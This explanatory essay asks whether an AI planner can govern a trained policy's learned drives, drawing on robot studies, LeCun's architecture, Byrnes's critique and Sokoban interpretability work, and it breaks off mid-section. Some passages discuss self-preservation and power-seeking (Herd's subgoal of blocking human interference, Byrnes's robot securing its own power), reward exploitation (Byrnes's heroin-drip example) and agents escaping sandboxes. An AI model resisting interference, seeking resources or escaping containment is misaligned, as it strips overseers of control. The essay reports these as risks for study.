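# Can a planning module reliably govern an AI system's learned drives?

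## What planners, policies and learned drives are, and what governing requires

Many AI systems that act over long periods, especially robots, divide the work between a planner and a policy. The planner compares possible courses of action by their predicted outcomes and selects a goal, a subgoal (a smaller target on the way to the goal) or an action. The policy is a learned mapping from situations, and sometimes a command, to actions. In a household robot, the planner might choose "pick up the bowl", and the policy then turns camera images and that phrase into arm movements. Engineers train the policy on recorded demonstrations or by trial and error, and this training also gives it tendencies that nobody wrote down and that the planner did not choose. To govern the policy, the planner has to make behaviour follow its current goal even when one of those tendencies would lead to different behaviour.

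Suppose engineers train a kitchen robot on demonstrations in which the bowl always goes on the plate. A user then asks for the bowl on the stove, and the planner gives the policy the subgoal "bowl on the stove". The policy receives a picture of a familiar table, where the bowl only ever went on the plate in training, along with a subgoal that was never paired with that picture.

*LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) reports a test close to this case. It used π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence. Such a model is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. In simulated table-top scenes, π0.5 succeeded at its trained tasks 97% of the time. When the experimenters changed the place named in the instruction from the plate to the stove in the same scenes, it failed in all 80 attempts. The experimenters wrote the instructions themselves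 instead of using a separate planner, but the policy gets the same kind of input either way.

### The parts of the system

Robots with a planner above a policy are now common, and *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) lists several. Figure AI's Helix has a slow vision-language model (a network trained on pictures and text) that sends a vector of numbers to a fast policy. In Hi Robot, a model of the same kind chooses the next step for the policy below it, and Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5 works with a second model that acts as orchestrator. A language model in this position may never compute an explicit prediction, but it counts as a planner to the extent that its choice of steps depends on where those steps would lead. Single policies that write out some reasoning before they move are a less clear case. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, cautions that such reasoning does not by itself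 create a planner with a policy under it.

To predict outcomes, a planner needs a world model, which is a learned predictor of what will happen if the system takes an action. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) counts a predictor as a world model only if its predictions are good enough to improve a policy. If the model correctly predicts where the bowl will end up, it doesn't need to simulate the kitchen perfectly.

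The planner also needs a way to tell good outcomes from bad ones. Often this is a learned value, also called a critic, which estimates how good a state or an action is. In the usual notation, also used in *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), s is a state, a is an action, r is a reward, π is the policy, V(s) is the value of a state, and Q(s, a) is the value of an action in that state. The value estimates the sum of future rewards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ for each step of delay.

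### Choosing by predicted outcome and choosing by stored value

*Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes model-based choice as a search through a tree. The current state is the root, and each branch is an action and the state it would probably lead to. The search adds up the value of the states along each path and picks the path with the highest total. Because it values outcomes at the moment of choice, a new goal changes the choice immediately. When the request switches from the plate to the stove, the path that ends at the plate loses its value, and the robot can reject it without new practice.

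Model-free choice skips the search. The system stores a value for each state or action and corrects it after every experience by a fraction of the prediction error

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

which is the reward just received, plus the discounted stored value of the next state s′, minus the stored value of the present one. Nothing in the resulting number records which outcome produced it. Suppose "plate" has a stored value of 0.9 and "stove" 0.1, and each unrewarded trip to the plate removes a tenth of what is left of the plate's value. If the robot always takes the higher value, it will carry the bowl to the plate 21 more times before the stove comes out ahead.

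Many robot policies do not store values. They are trained to copy demonstrated actions, so they learn a tendency to move in a certain way when presented with a certain scene, which is closer to a reflex. Such a policy can still take a command as an input, but how much the command changes the output depends on whether the demonstrated actions varied with the command during training.

According to *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, using stored values takes little computation but adapts slowly, whereas planning adapts quickly but takes a great deal of computation. The planner's flexibility also depends on the quality of its model, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) restricts the method to cases where the data cover the possible states and actions well enough. In practice, the two approaches are combined. A planner that can search only a few steps ahead often uses a learned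 value to score the point where the search stops, so part of the planner is also learned in training.

Psychologists similarly distinguish between goal-directed action and habit in animals and people. Goal-directed action changes as soon as its outcome gains or loses value. A situation triggers a habit, which continues even after its outcome has lost its value.

### What counts as a learned drive

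A learned drive is a disposition, acquired in training, that favours certain actions in certain situations whatever the current plan is. If a robot puts the bowl on the plate when the planner has chosen the plate, that is no evidence for or against a drive. The evidence comes from what the robot still does when the command changes or is removed. In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) gave a trained π0.5 an empty instruction. In one of the trials they show, the robot put the bowl on the plate anyway, and in another it turned on the stove. Both were tasks from its training.

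Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, express the same idea as a formula:

P(a | o, l) ∝ P(a | o) · P(l | a, o).

Here o is what the cameras show, l is the instruction and a is the action. The factor P(a | o) is the preference that the scene alone produces, and P(l | a, o) measures how well the instruction fits an action. The paper presents this as a conceptual picture, but invented numbers can illustrate it. If the scene alone gives the plate 99% and the stove 1%, the instruction must fit the stove 99 times better than the plate to make the two equally likely. Even if it fits the stove 20 times better, the arm goes to the plate about 83% of the time.

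Such a preference can arise without any fault in the training procedure. LIBERO, the simulation benchmark from which Hou and Zhao took their scenes, typically has one task per table layout. The picture alone then determines the right action, so a policy that doesn't use the instruction fits the demonstrations as well as one that does.

Learned and innate drives have different origins. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* contrasts dogs salivating at food, a reaction shaped by evolution, with learned responses such as pressing a lever for food. In a machine, the nearest equivalent of an innate drive is a response that an engineer wrote by hand, such as an arm halting when a force sensor trips. Anyone with access to the code can find that rule and delete it. A learned drive, such as the pull towards the plate, is spread over the weights of a network, so there is no line of code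 to delete.

A drive is also not a goal. By Dolan and Dayan's two criteria, behaviour is goal-directed when it reflects knowledge of what the action leads to and the outcome is desirable at the moment of choice. A pull towards the plate can exist without meeting either criterion. It may carry the bowl there even when the plate is cracked or nobody has any use for a bowl on a plate.

Drives are harder to distinguish from skills, because a missing skill and a strong drive can produce the same failure. Yang and colleagues define a skill as an operation paired with the thing it applies to, such as picking up a red cube or placing an object on a blue plate. A skill is therefore something the robot can do, whether or not it tends to do it, as it would with a drive. In a scene where "put the bowl on the stove" was among the trained tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 97% of trials, so it can make the movement.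 But Hou and Zhao's 80 failures occurred in different scenes, and some may reflect a skill that did not carry over to a new layout.

### What a planner can do about a drive

The most common way for a planner to govern a policy is to command a subgoal. This takes little computation and leaves the details of movement to the policy, but it works only to the extent that the command influences the policy. *RoboDuo* (2026), which describes a robot system run by a program that a language model writes, points out that an input to a policy can change what the policy attends to but cannot end a movement, test the result, retry or hand control to another policy.

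The planner can also veto actions. In RoboDuo, a check uses the camera image to test whether a subgoal holds, and the program decides what happens next. Arbitration is the general name for the process that decides whether the planner or a learned policy determines the next action. A shield is a narrower mechanism that blocks or replaces actions that would leave a set of states defined as safe. A veto alone may not be enough to complete the task. Stopping the arm above the plate keeps the bowl off the plate, but the bowl will reach the stove only if another policy or a second attempt can supply the right movement.

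A gentler intervention changes how the options are scored. The planner may let the policy propose several movements and pick the one with the best predicted outcome, or it may shift the weighting inside the policy's output. Fang and colleagues do the latter with a simple rule. They compute one action with the instruction and one without it, and move further along the difference:

a = a(without) + ω · [a(with) − a(without)].

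When the weight ω is 1, this is the ordinary policy. At 1.5, the setting used for π0.5, the instruction counts 1.5 times as much. The weight was fixed in advance in the experiments, but a planner could adjust it. Too large a weight makes the movement imprecise, and no weight can give the policy a skill it lacks.

Finally, the planner can retrain the policy. In DYNA, a method Dolan and Dayan discuss as a possible account of what brains do during rest, a model-based system generates imagined experience and a model-free system learns from it. Retraining is the only one of these means that removes the drive instead of working against it each time, but it is slow and its effects do not always extend across tasks. When Hou and Zhao retrained π0.5 on a single new task, success on that task rose from 3.75% to 90%. When they used five new tasks and one old one, success on the new tasks reached 28%.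 It fell to 4% when they mixed in all 40 original tasks, so old examples can restore the old drive.

### What reliable government requires

Whichever means the planner uses, five conditions have to hold before anyone can rely on it.

1. The planner's goal is the intended one. If the user wanted the soup warm and the planner's goal is merely a bowl that touches the stove, perfect execution will not help.
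2. The plan is sound. The world model has to predict, for instance, that a plastic bowl will melt on a hot ring.
3. The plan causes the action. The bowl must reach the stove because the plan named the stove, and would have gone elsewhere had the plan named another place.
4. The planner intervenes when needed. If the arm drifts towards the plate, something has to detect it in time and have the power to stop or redirect it.
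5. All of this holds under distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in use and those met in training.

Ordinary success rates are weak evidence of whether the plan causes the behaviour, because in familiar scenes the plan and the drive usually favour the same action. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a stricter test, which is to keep the scene fixed, change the instruction to another feasible task, and check whether the behaviour changes too. The causal condition and the need to intervene can also partly substitute for each other. Little supervision is needed if the policy follows every command, and a less reliable policy is acceptable if the planner catches every deviation early.

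Distribution shift is easy to underestimate because it can occur in familiar scenes. A robot may have seen the table, the bowl and the stove in training but never received this particular instruction in that scene. Fang and colleagues note that demonstrations usually cover only a few of the tasks a scene allows, so a robot can encounter a shift as soon as it is deployed, even in a familiar kitchen.

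How reliably a policy must follow the planner depends on the length of the task. Suppose a task has 50 steps and the policy follows the planner at each step with probability 0.98, independently of the other steps. The chance of a run without any deviation is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. At 99% per step it is about 61%, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which uses the same formula as a baseline, finds that it drops below one half at 69 steps. To complete 95% of 50-step tasks without deviation, the policy would have to follow the planner 99.9% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) stresses that when per-step reliability is already high, small improvements make much longer runs possible. The length at which half of all runs have no deviation is about 34 steps at 98%, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%.

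The weakest assumption in this calculation is that deviations at different steps are independent. If every 50-step run contains exactly one deviation, the average is 98% and no run is clean. The average is also 98% if 2% of runs go wrong at every step and the rest never do, but then 98% of runs are clean. Independence is especially doubtful for learned drives, because they attach to particular situations. For example, a policy could average 98% by always carrying out 49 of 50 equally common commands and never carrying out the one about the stove.

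A deviation also need not become a failure if something catches it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models a run as clean, contaminated by an error or irreversibly failed. In that model, long-run survival depends mainly on how often detection leads to recovery. For the kitchen robot, avoiding failure would then depend largely on whether something notices the arm above the plate.

Opinions differ on whether a planner can meet these demands. Some argue that an explicit planner makes a system controllable because the goal sits in one place, where people can inspect and change it. Others argue that the planner depends on the drives it should govern, since training also shaped which options it considers and how it scores them. A third, more defensive approach gives up on controlling the drives and instead limits what they can do, using shields and restricted powers that hold whatever the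 policy outputs.

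## The case that an explicit planner makes an AI system controllable

The argument for controllability is that a planner's goal is a separate quantity, which the planner computes and chooses actions to minimise or maximise. An engineer who changes that quantity can therefore expect different behaviour at the next decision.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, makes the most detailed case that an explicit planner makes an AI system controllable. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) asked for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

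### LeCun's architecture

LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes an agent with six modules. A perception module estimates the state of the world from sensor readings, and a world model predicts later states from that estimate. A cost module gives each state a single number, which LeCun calls its energy and describes as the agent's discomfort. An actor proposes actions, a short-term memory stores states with their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task.

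The cost module is where control is supposed to come from. It adds two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s), with IC(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) and TC(s) = Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s).

IC is the intrinsic cost, which engineers write and training never changes. For a robot, LeCun suggests terms for force overloads, dangerous heat and low battery, and also social terms, such as discomfort at human pain. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints. TC is the trainable critic, a learned value that predicts future intrinsic cost. It learns by taking a past state and the intrinsic cost that followed it from memory, then reducing the gap between that cost and its own estimate. The critic spares the agent long simulations, and the configurator can set subgoals by changing what the critic measures.

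The configurator sets the weights u and v, so in principle it could set a safety term's weight to zero. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost closed to learning and outside modification, and he warns that adjusting its weights in complex ways could make the agent's basic drives, including its guardrails, hard to control. The editable part is therefore mainly the task, and the guardrails are supposed to stay as the engineers wrote them.

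The agent can act in two ways. In Mode 2, the deliberate one, it runs through a loop:

1. Perception estimates the current state.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. The cost module adds up the cost of those states.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, and the loop returns to the prediction step until the total is low.
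6. The agent carries out only the first action or the first few, looks again and starts over.
7. The memory keeps the states and costs, which later train the critic.

Because every module is differentiable, the actor can compute which way to change each action to reduce the cost. Control engineers have long used this procedure, which they call model-predictive control, but in LeCun's version the system learns its world model and part of its cost.

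In Mode 1, the agent acts by reflex. A policy maps the state straight to an action, a = A(s), without using the world model or the cost. LeCun includes this mode because planning is slow and ties up the agent's only world model. After the agent has planned a task, training adjusts the policy until it reproduces the planned actions, so the agent can then do the task without planning.

A guardrail in the cost module does not directly control a Mode 1 action. It influences the action only through the plans that the policy copied, which reflect the costs in force when the agent made them. If someone then changes the cost, the planner responds at once, but the policy may keep producing the old action until the configurator adjusts it or the agent retrains it. A learned drive could therefore develop in the policy of LeCun's own design.

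The 2024 lecture is more explicit about safety. It divides the cost into a task objective, which measures the distance to the goal, and guardrail objectives, which nobody may change and which apply to every predicted state along the way. A plan that reaches the goal by a harmful route should therefore score badly. The lecture also arranges planners in a hierarchy. For a trip from an office at New York University to Paris, the top level minimises the distance to Paris and predicts that the traveller should first be at the airport. Reaching the airport becomes the goal of the level below, which plans the walk to the street and the taxi ride. Each level has its own guardrails.

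In that arrangement the lower level is a planner too. LeCun recommended replacing reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) with model-predictive control, and keeping it only to correct the world model or the critic when a plan turns out differently from the prediction. An agent built that way would contain few policies with drives to govern. Helix and Hi Robot lack this advantage because they use trained policies.

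### How one cost term changes a plan

Suppose the kitchen robot has to carry the bowl to the stove, and someone's hand is resting on the table in between. The planner compares three plans. It predicts how far from the stove each plan will leave the bowl, how much effort the movement will take, and how close the arm will come to the hand, summed over the path. The numbers are invented.

| Plan | Distance left | Effort | Closeness to hand | Total without guardrail | Total with guardrail |
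|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Around the hand | 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Stay put | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Without a guardrail, the robot goes straight across. When the term that penalizes closeness to the hand has a weight of 1, the robot goes around the hand. The world model makes the same predictions in both cases, without any retraining.

The robot takes the detour at any weight between 0.8 and 12. Above 12, even the detour is penalized too heavily, so the robot stays where it is, which is safe but accomplishes nothing.

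The same table also shows how a guardrail of this kind can fail. If the detour took 5 units of effort instead of 4, its total would be 5.5 and the robot would go past the hand, because a sum lets enough convenience outweigh a given amount of danger. The failure is worse if the camera partly misses the hand and the world model wrongly predicts a closeness of 0.5 for the straight path. The straight path then beats the detour at every weight, even though the guardrail is working as written.

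A hard limit would deal with the trade-off. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, calls for planners to distinguish reward, safety cost and constraint. In the constrained form, the system maximises expected reward J_r while keeping expected safety cost J_c within a budget d, so no amount of reward can justify exceeding the budget. In practice, many methods enforce the budget through a penalty whose weight they adjust, and the survey warns that these methods may stay within it only on average if the cost critic is inaccurate. A hard limit would not help with the missed hand either.

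### What LeCun says now and what has been built

LeCun's position has hardened since he left Meta. In December 2025, on The Information Bottleneck podcast's *EP20* (2025), he called the plan to reach superintelligence by training ever larger language models "complete bullshit". He objects that today's agents act without being able to predict the effects of their actions, which he said in April 2026 "might be dangerous", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). AMI Labs, which has raised over a billion dollars, promises systems that plan sequences of actions "subject to safety guardrails".

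LeCun expects people to stay in charge because they will keep choosing the objective. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes planning as specifying a target state and letting an optimiser find the steps towards it. Even if AI systems become better researchers than humans, he says, "we will still be their boss".

When AI agents broke out of their test environments in 2026, LeCun said that they had done what people asked and that the "sandboxes were leaky" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He called such incidents totally preventable. That may be right, but a better sandbox limits what a system can do, and it would help whether or not the system had a planner.

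The architecture took years to become a working system. Its core is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, a world model that predicts an abstract summary of the future without details such as the exact pixels of the next video frame. *VJEPA* (2026) describes LeCun's hierarchical version as a blueprint with no specified training objective or learning algorithm. It also cites a JEPA trained on internet video that, after some further training on the effects of actions, planned robot movements for tasks it had not practised.

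*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) provides a method for training the hierarchy. Each level predicts twice as far ahead per step as the one below. The top level searches for actions that minimise the squared distance between its last predicted state and the goal. Its first predicted state then becomes the target for the next level down, and the lowest level outputs movements. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot steered by three levels reached its goal in 73% of trials, against 18% with a single level, and the planning took less computation. Most of the improvement came from the subgoals, since the three-level model succeeded in only 21% to 22% of trials when it scored plans in its abstract terms without breaking the task into subgoals.

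This is good evidence that a hierarchy of planners can guide itself with subgoals that nobody wrote by hand, which LeCun had left as an open problem in 2022. It is weaker evidence about robots in kitchens, because the tests on real-robot recordings were offline and a three-level hierarchy did poorly in a block-pushing task, probably because the short training episodes left too few usable clips. The planning equations contain only distances to goals and subgoals, with no guardrail.

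One of the paper's findings makes guardrails harder to place: the higher levels drop whatever changes too fast to predict. In a simulation of four rooms, the position of an independently moving object was progressively harder to recover from the higher levels. If that object were a person, a guardrail at the top would have little information about where the person was. The lower levels would have to provide the protection, and although they retain more detail, they predict less far ahead.

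*LeWAM* (2026) presents a single JEPA that can output an action directly, roughly as in Mode 1, or sample several actions and use its world model to pick among them, roughly as in Mode 2.

### Aligning the part that steers

Seth Herd, who built computational models of human decision-making before turning to AI safety, makes an argument that does not depend on LeCun's design. He separates three kinds of steering. In the weakest, a critic helps to train the policy but plays no part in choosing actions afterwards. The system then acts out of habit, much as a person might open the fridge on the way past without being hungry. A critic steers more strongly when it scores predicted outcomes at the moment of choice, as in AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. The most flexible systems form an explicit goal, such as going to a shop for a snack, and plan how to reach it. They can work backwards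 from the goal and split it into subgoals.

Herd claims that aligning the steering part is somewhat simpler than aligning everything it steers. Developers of a language-model agent could write its top-level goal in ordinary language and include in that goal that the agent should accept correction. For a system trained by reinforcement learning, he favours a plan by Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, in which developers get the network to represent a concept such as human flourishing and then strengthen the connection from that representation to the critic.

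He acknowledges that both methods give only a loose match with human values, and he leaves open whether that is enough and whether it would last while the system keeps learning. He also thinks that steering makes a system more dangerous, because anything able to form useful subgoals can form the subgoal of preventing people from interfering. Steering makes the system easier to direct, but it also makes the system more effective at pursuing a badly chosen goal.

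In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini reach a stronger conclusion about language agents, which they define as systems that keep their goals, beliefs and plans as written text that a language model reads and updates to decide what to do. They argue that this design reduces three familiar risks. Developers do not have to capture the goal in a reward formula, which they might get wrong. The agent does not have to infer its goal from training rewards, which could teach it the wrong one, as when a robot learns "plate" where its trainers meant "wherever the user says". And people can read the plan before the agent acts on it.

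This argument depends entirely on the written goal determining what the agent does. The language model that takes the goal as input was also trained, and if its own tendencies determine the action, an overseer learns very little from reading the goal file.

### SayCan

An early robot system shows what the arrangement looks like with a language model on top. Google researchers built SayCan in 2022. The robot had a fixed list of skills, each with a short description, and chose among them by a product:

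score = p(skill is useful for the instruction) × p(skill succeeds from here).

A language model supplied the first number, and a learned value function supplied the second by estimating from the current state how likely the skill was to succeed. Suppose someone has spilled a drink and asks for help. The language model might give 0.5 to "find a vacuum cleaner" and 0.3 to "find a sponge". If there is no vacuum cleaner nearby, the chance of finding one might be 0.02, compared with 0.9 for the sponge. The products are 0.01 and 0.27, so the robot looks for the sponge. It then adds that step to the record and scores the list again.

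SayCan supports the case for control because a new instruction produces a new plan without retraining. It also shows how much of such a planner can be learned. It has no world model to simulate the outcome of a whole sequence of skills, and both factors in the score it uses to choose skills come from training. If the learned value function wrongly puts a skill's chance of success near zero, the robot will almost never choose that skill, however clearly the user asks for it.

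On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, the robot chose a correct sequence 84% of the time and completed it 74% of the time, so about one in eight correct plans failed in execution.

### The argument as premises

Stripped of the details of each design, the case for control has four premises:

1. The objective is explicit, and people can edit it.
2. The system chooses its actions by optimising that objective at run time.
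3. A new objective therefore changes behaviour without retraining.
4. The policies below the planner carry out the subgoals they receive.

If all four hold, whoever sets the objective controls the system.

The planner's objective is only partly explicit. In LeCun's equation, the planner minimises the sum of an intrinsic cost, which people can read, and the output of a trainable critic, which is another neural network. Byrnes objects that nobody knows how to write even the intrinsic cost so that it reliably produces kind behaviour.

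Optimising at run time helps only if the predictions are accurate for the plans the optimiser considers. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) progressively increased the influence of world-model predictions on language-model agents' actions, but safety did not improve steadily. Letting the predictions constrain the agents' choices gave useful protection in some cases, but the benefit varied with the model and the environment, and it could lower task completion, much as an overweighted guardrail leaves the kitchen robot standing still. The harder test is a planner that searches beyond the data its world model learned from, because an optimiser will choose a plan that scores well only because of a prediction error as readily as one that is actually good.

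Some direct evidence supports the claim that an AI system can adopt new behaviour without retraining. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a safety filter for robots that accepts a new constraint at run time, given as an image of the situation to avoid. Earlier filters of this type guarded against a fixed set of failures. The new filter had to learn to take such instructions through training in which any image from the world model's data could serve as the constraint. An unfamiliar kind of hazard may therefore lie outside what it learned, and trials with commands and conditions beyond the training range test for this limit. Experiments on habit test whether animals and people can change their behaviour without retraining.

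The premise that the lower policies obey the planner is the most vulnerable to learned drives, as π0.5's failures with the stove suggest, and the planner's design can do least to secure it. Further tests of obedience in robot policies show how general this problem is, and studies of language-model agents show whether an agent follows a plan it wrote itself. Some patients with prefrontal damage offer a human comparison, because they can say what they ought to do but still not do it. Research on ego depletion, the disputed idea that self-control weakens with use, examines whether a person who can override an impulse once can keep doing so.

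## The case that the planner depends on the drives it is meant to govern

The case for control treats the planner and the learned drives as separate parts, with the planner in control. Two arguments challenge this. One is that a planner needs a score to choose between plans, and much of that score comes from training. The other is that planning and learned policy are hard to separate, because a policy can learn to plan by itself and engineers often train policies to copy a planner's results.

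### A planner needs something to score plans with

A world model can predict that one plan will leave the bowl on the stove and another will leave it on the plate, but the prediction alone gives no reason to choose either plan. David Hume made the general point in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". By passions he meant desires, aversions and emotions. In his view, we can discover by reasoning that a desired thing does not exist, or that a chosen means will not obtain it, and the desire to act then fades, but reasoning cannot supply the goal. Hume thought that when people seem to overcome a desire by reason, a calm passion such as the love of life has actually prevailed over a violent one.

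In LeCun's planner, the learned critic can outweigh the intrinsic cost that engineers wrote. Suppose the user names the stove and the written cost favours it. The planner can still choose a different place if the critic favours that place strongly enough.

| Plan | Explicit cost | Critic cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: bowl on the stove | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| B: bowl on the plate | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The system picks B because B's 4-point advantage on the critic's estimate outweighs A's 2-point advantage on the written cost. Halving the critic's weight would produce a tie, and any lower weight would make the system pick A. But the critic is meant to estimate costs that arise after the planner's predictions stop, so a robot with a weaker critic would be more short-sighted in every other task too.

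### Byrnes's critique of the written cost

Byrnes argues that even the written part of the score will probably contain something learned. LeCun includes social terms that depend on recognising human pain or joy, but does not explain how a program would do that. In one method Byrnes works out, people rate video frames from the robot's cameras from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether a nearby human is happy or is praising the robot. Engineers train a network to predict the ratings, freeze it and install it in the cost module. The module is then fixed, as LeCun requires, but part of its content is a learned value.

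A rating network could give an excellent score to something terrible. As an example, though not a prediction, Byrnes imagines a robot that straps people to beds and keeps them on a heroin drip until, in their delirium, they thank it. The rating network has to judge scenes unlike any that people rated, and the critic has to predict those judgements for plans nobody has tried. The planner's search can exploit errors in both, just as it can exploit errors in a world model.

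In LeCun's design, the cost module takes its input from the perception module and the world model. Human raters would therefore have to label internal variables whose meaning they may not understand, and further training of the world model could change that meaning while the cost has to stay the same. Engineers could slow the world model's learning, or allow it only between versions of the robot, but the robot would then adapt less.

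Terms that engineers can write by hand, such as a penalty for low battery, have a different problem. If the planner predicts that people may not recharge the robot, a plan in which the robot secures its own power supply will score well. Byrnes argues that deleting the battery term would not help much, because almost any goal is easier to reach if the robot has more resources and isn't switched off. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence.

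The critique shows that LeCun has not described a cost function that would make a robot kind, but it leaves open whether someone could. Byrnes guesses that the human equivalent would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode, but he thinks nobody knows what they are.

### Learned valuation in the brain

Byrnes's view of LeCun's design is based on a theory of the brain, which an essay in Asterisk explains for general readers. The theory divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, mainly the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, builds a model of the world and produces plans. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules that evolution fixed and supplies the rewards.

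Suppose a person thinks "I'll go to the gym." Learned predictors, perhaps hundreds or thousands of them, estimate how the steering subsystem will react to the thought. Byrnes calls these predictors thought assessors. One estimates how good the thought is overall, and others predict specific reactions such as crying or goosebumps. The steering subsystem combines these estimates with signals such as pain and hunger to give the thought a valence, a single measure of whether it is worth pursuing. It can accept or override the estimate of how good the thought is overall. A thought with positive valence persists and can lead to action, while one with negative valence is replaced by another thought.

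On this account, when a dieter refuses chocolate, the same valuation has scored two thoughts, "eat the chocolate" and "stay on the diet", and the second has scored higher, so the dieter has not used a planner to overrule a drive. The second thought can win because it includes a purpose, such as feeling well next month, that the dieter's brain has learned to value. This is close to what Hume called a calm passion. A robot built the same way would follow a plan against a drive only if its learned values, taken together, favoured the plan.

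The essay in Asterisk gives some supporting evidence. A 2023 study found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had specified detailed rules there. Young songbirds memorise an older bird's song and then practise it, and some of their dopamine neurons fire according to how closely each note matches the memory, so the bird's brain computes a reward from something it has learned. These findings support the existence of many specific teaching signals, but they bear less on whether every plan has to pass a learned valuation. The essay also acknowledges that Byrnes has not fully worked out the biology or the algorithms.

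Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, leads to a similar conclusion without a single overall verdict. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that past rewards created and that certain situations activate. A person may have one shard that responds to sweets and another that responds to friends in trouble. When the person considers a plan, each active shard makes that plan more or less likely to be chosen, depending on its predicted results. Planning is then a tool through which the shards influence action. If a machine developed in this way, the same written goal could lead to different plans in two kitchens because different shards would be active in each. Shard theory is mainly a hypothesis about how values form, and nobody has shown that robots with planners develop this way.

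### Planning inside a trained policy

The second argument begins with evidence that a policy can itself plan, so the planner above it may not be the only part of the system that does. The evidence comes from experiments with Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues designed a network that plays it well. They gave it no world model or search procedure, only rewards for solving levels. The network runs its three layers three times before every move.

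Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside such a network. They trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to read the network's internal activity at each square of the board and predict from which direction the player would next step onto the square and in which direction a box would next leave it. These probes did far better than probes that read only the board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the network first represented an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the experimenters made the player stand still for five steps, the represented plan became more accurate.

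A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and the network normally took the short one. They added activity that meant "never" along the short route and activity for the first step of the long route. When they altered the player's planned path, the network solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of trials, depending on the layer. Random changes of similar size did so in 28% to 34%. Altering the planned path of a box worked in 56% to 81% of trials, against 4% to 32% for random changes.

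*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that a probe could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The network sometimes walked in circles before an irreversible push, and its plan changed faster than usual while it did so. When the experimenters tried to control the network on hard levels, their edits made a box go in the chosen direction only 49% of the time, partly because the network tended not to follow edits that would get a box stuck. If any of the three alternative directions counted as a success, the rate was 82.5%. When the experimenters stopped imposing a poor plan, the network in most cases formed and followed a better one.

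So the policy returned to its own plan once the outside influence ended. But the experimenters edited only one square at a time, so the rest of the old plan remained in the network and may have restored the edited part. The network had also never received commands in training. A robot policy trained with subgoals might follow them more consistently.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) helps explain how the network makes its plans. It identifies 59 internal channels that store future moves directly, most of them for a particular direction. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. Learned connections extend a route square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative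 values that travel back along a route and remove it. Where two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

The 2024 study found no sign that the network compared complete plans by their value, though with low confidence. The later study reports that the network does select among competing routes, using activity that resembles a learned value, but that this value differs from the reward used in training. Each step reduced the training reward by 0.1 points, but the stored values do not reflect route length. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route connects to the target first. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

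Sokoban suits this kind of network unusually well because the network's internal grid matches the board. Bush and colleagues also found planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a network of a different type, but they leave open whether ordinary agents in ordinary environments learn to plan. The results show that a policy can contain a planner that nobody built, but it is unknown whether the policies in today's household robots contain one.

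### Copying plans into policies

A policy can also acquire plans because engineers put them there. AlphaZero's training is the standard example:

1. A network takes the position on the board and outputs a probability for each move, which is its policy, and an estimate of the result, which is its value.
2. A tree search explores possible continuations. The probabilities guide it towards certain moves, and the value scores the positions where it stops.
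3. The search counts how often it visited each move, N(s, a), and turns the counts into new probabilities.
4. The program chooses a move from these probabilities and plays on to the end of the game.
5. Training brings the network's probabilities closer to those of the search, as *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes, and its value closer to the actual result.
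6. The updated network guides the next search.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) gives the formula for the third step:

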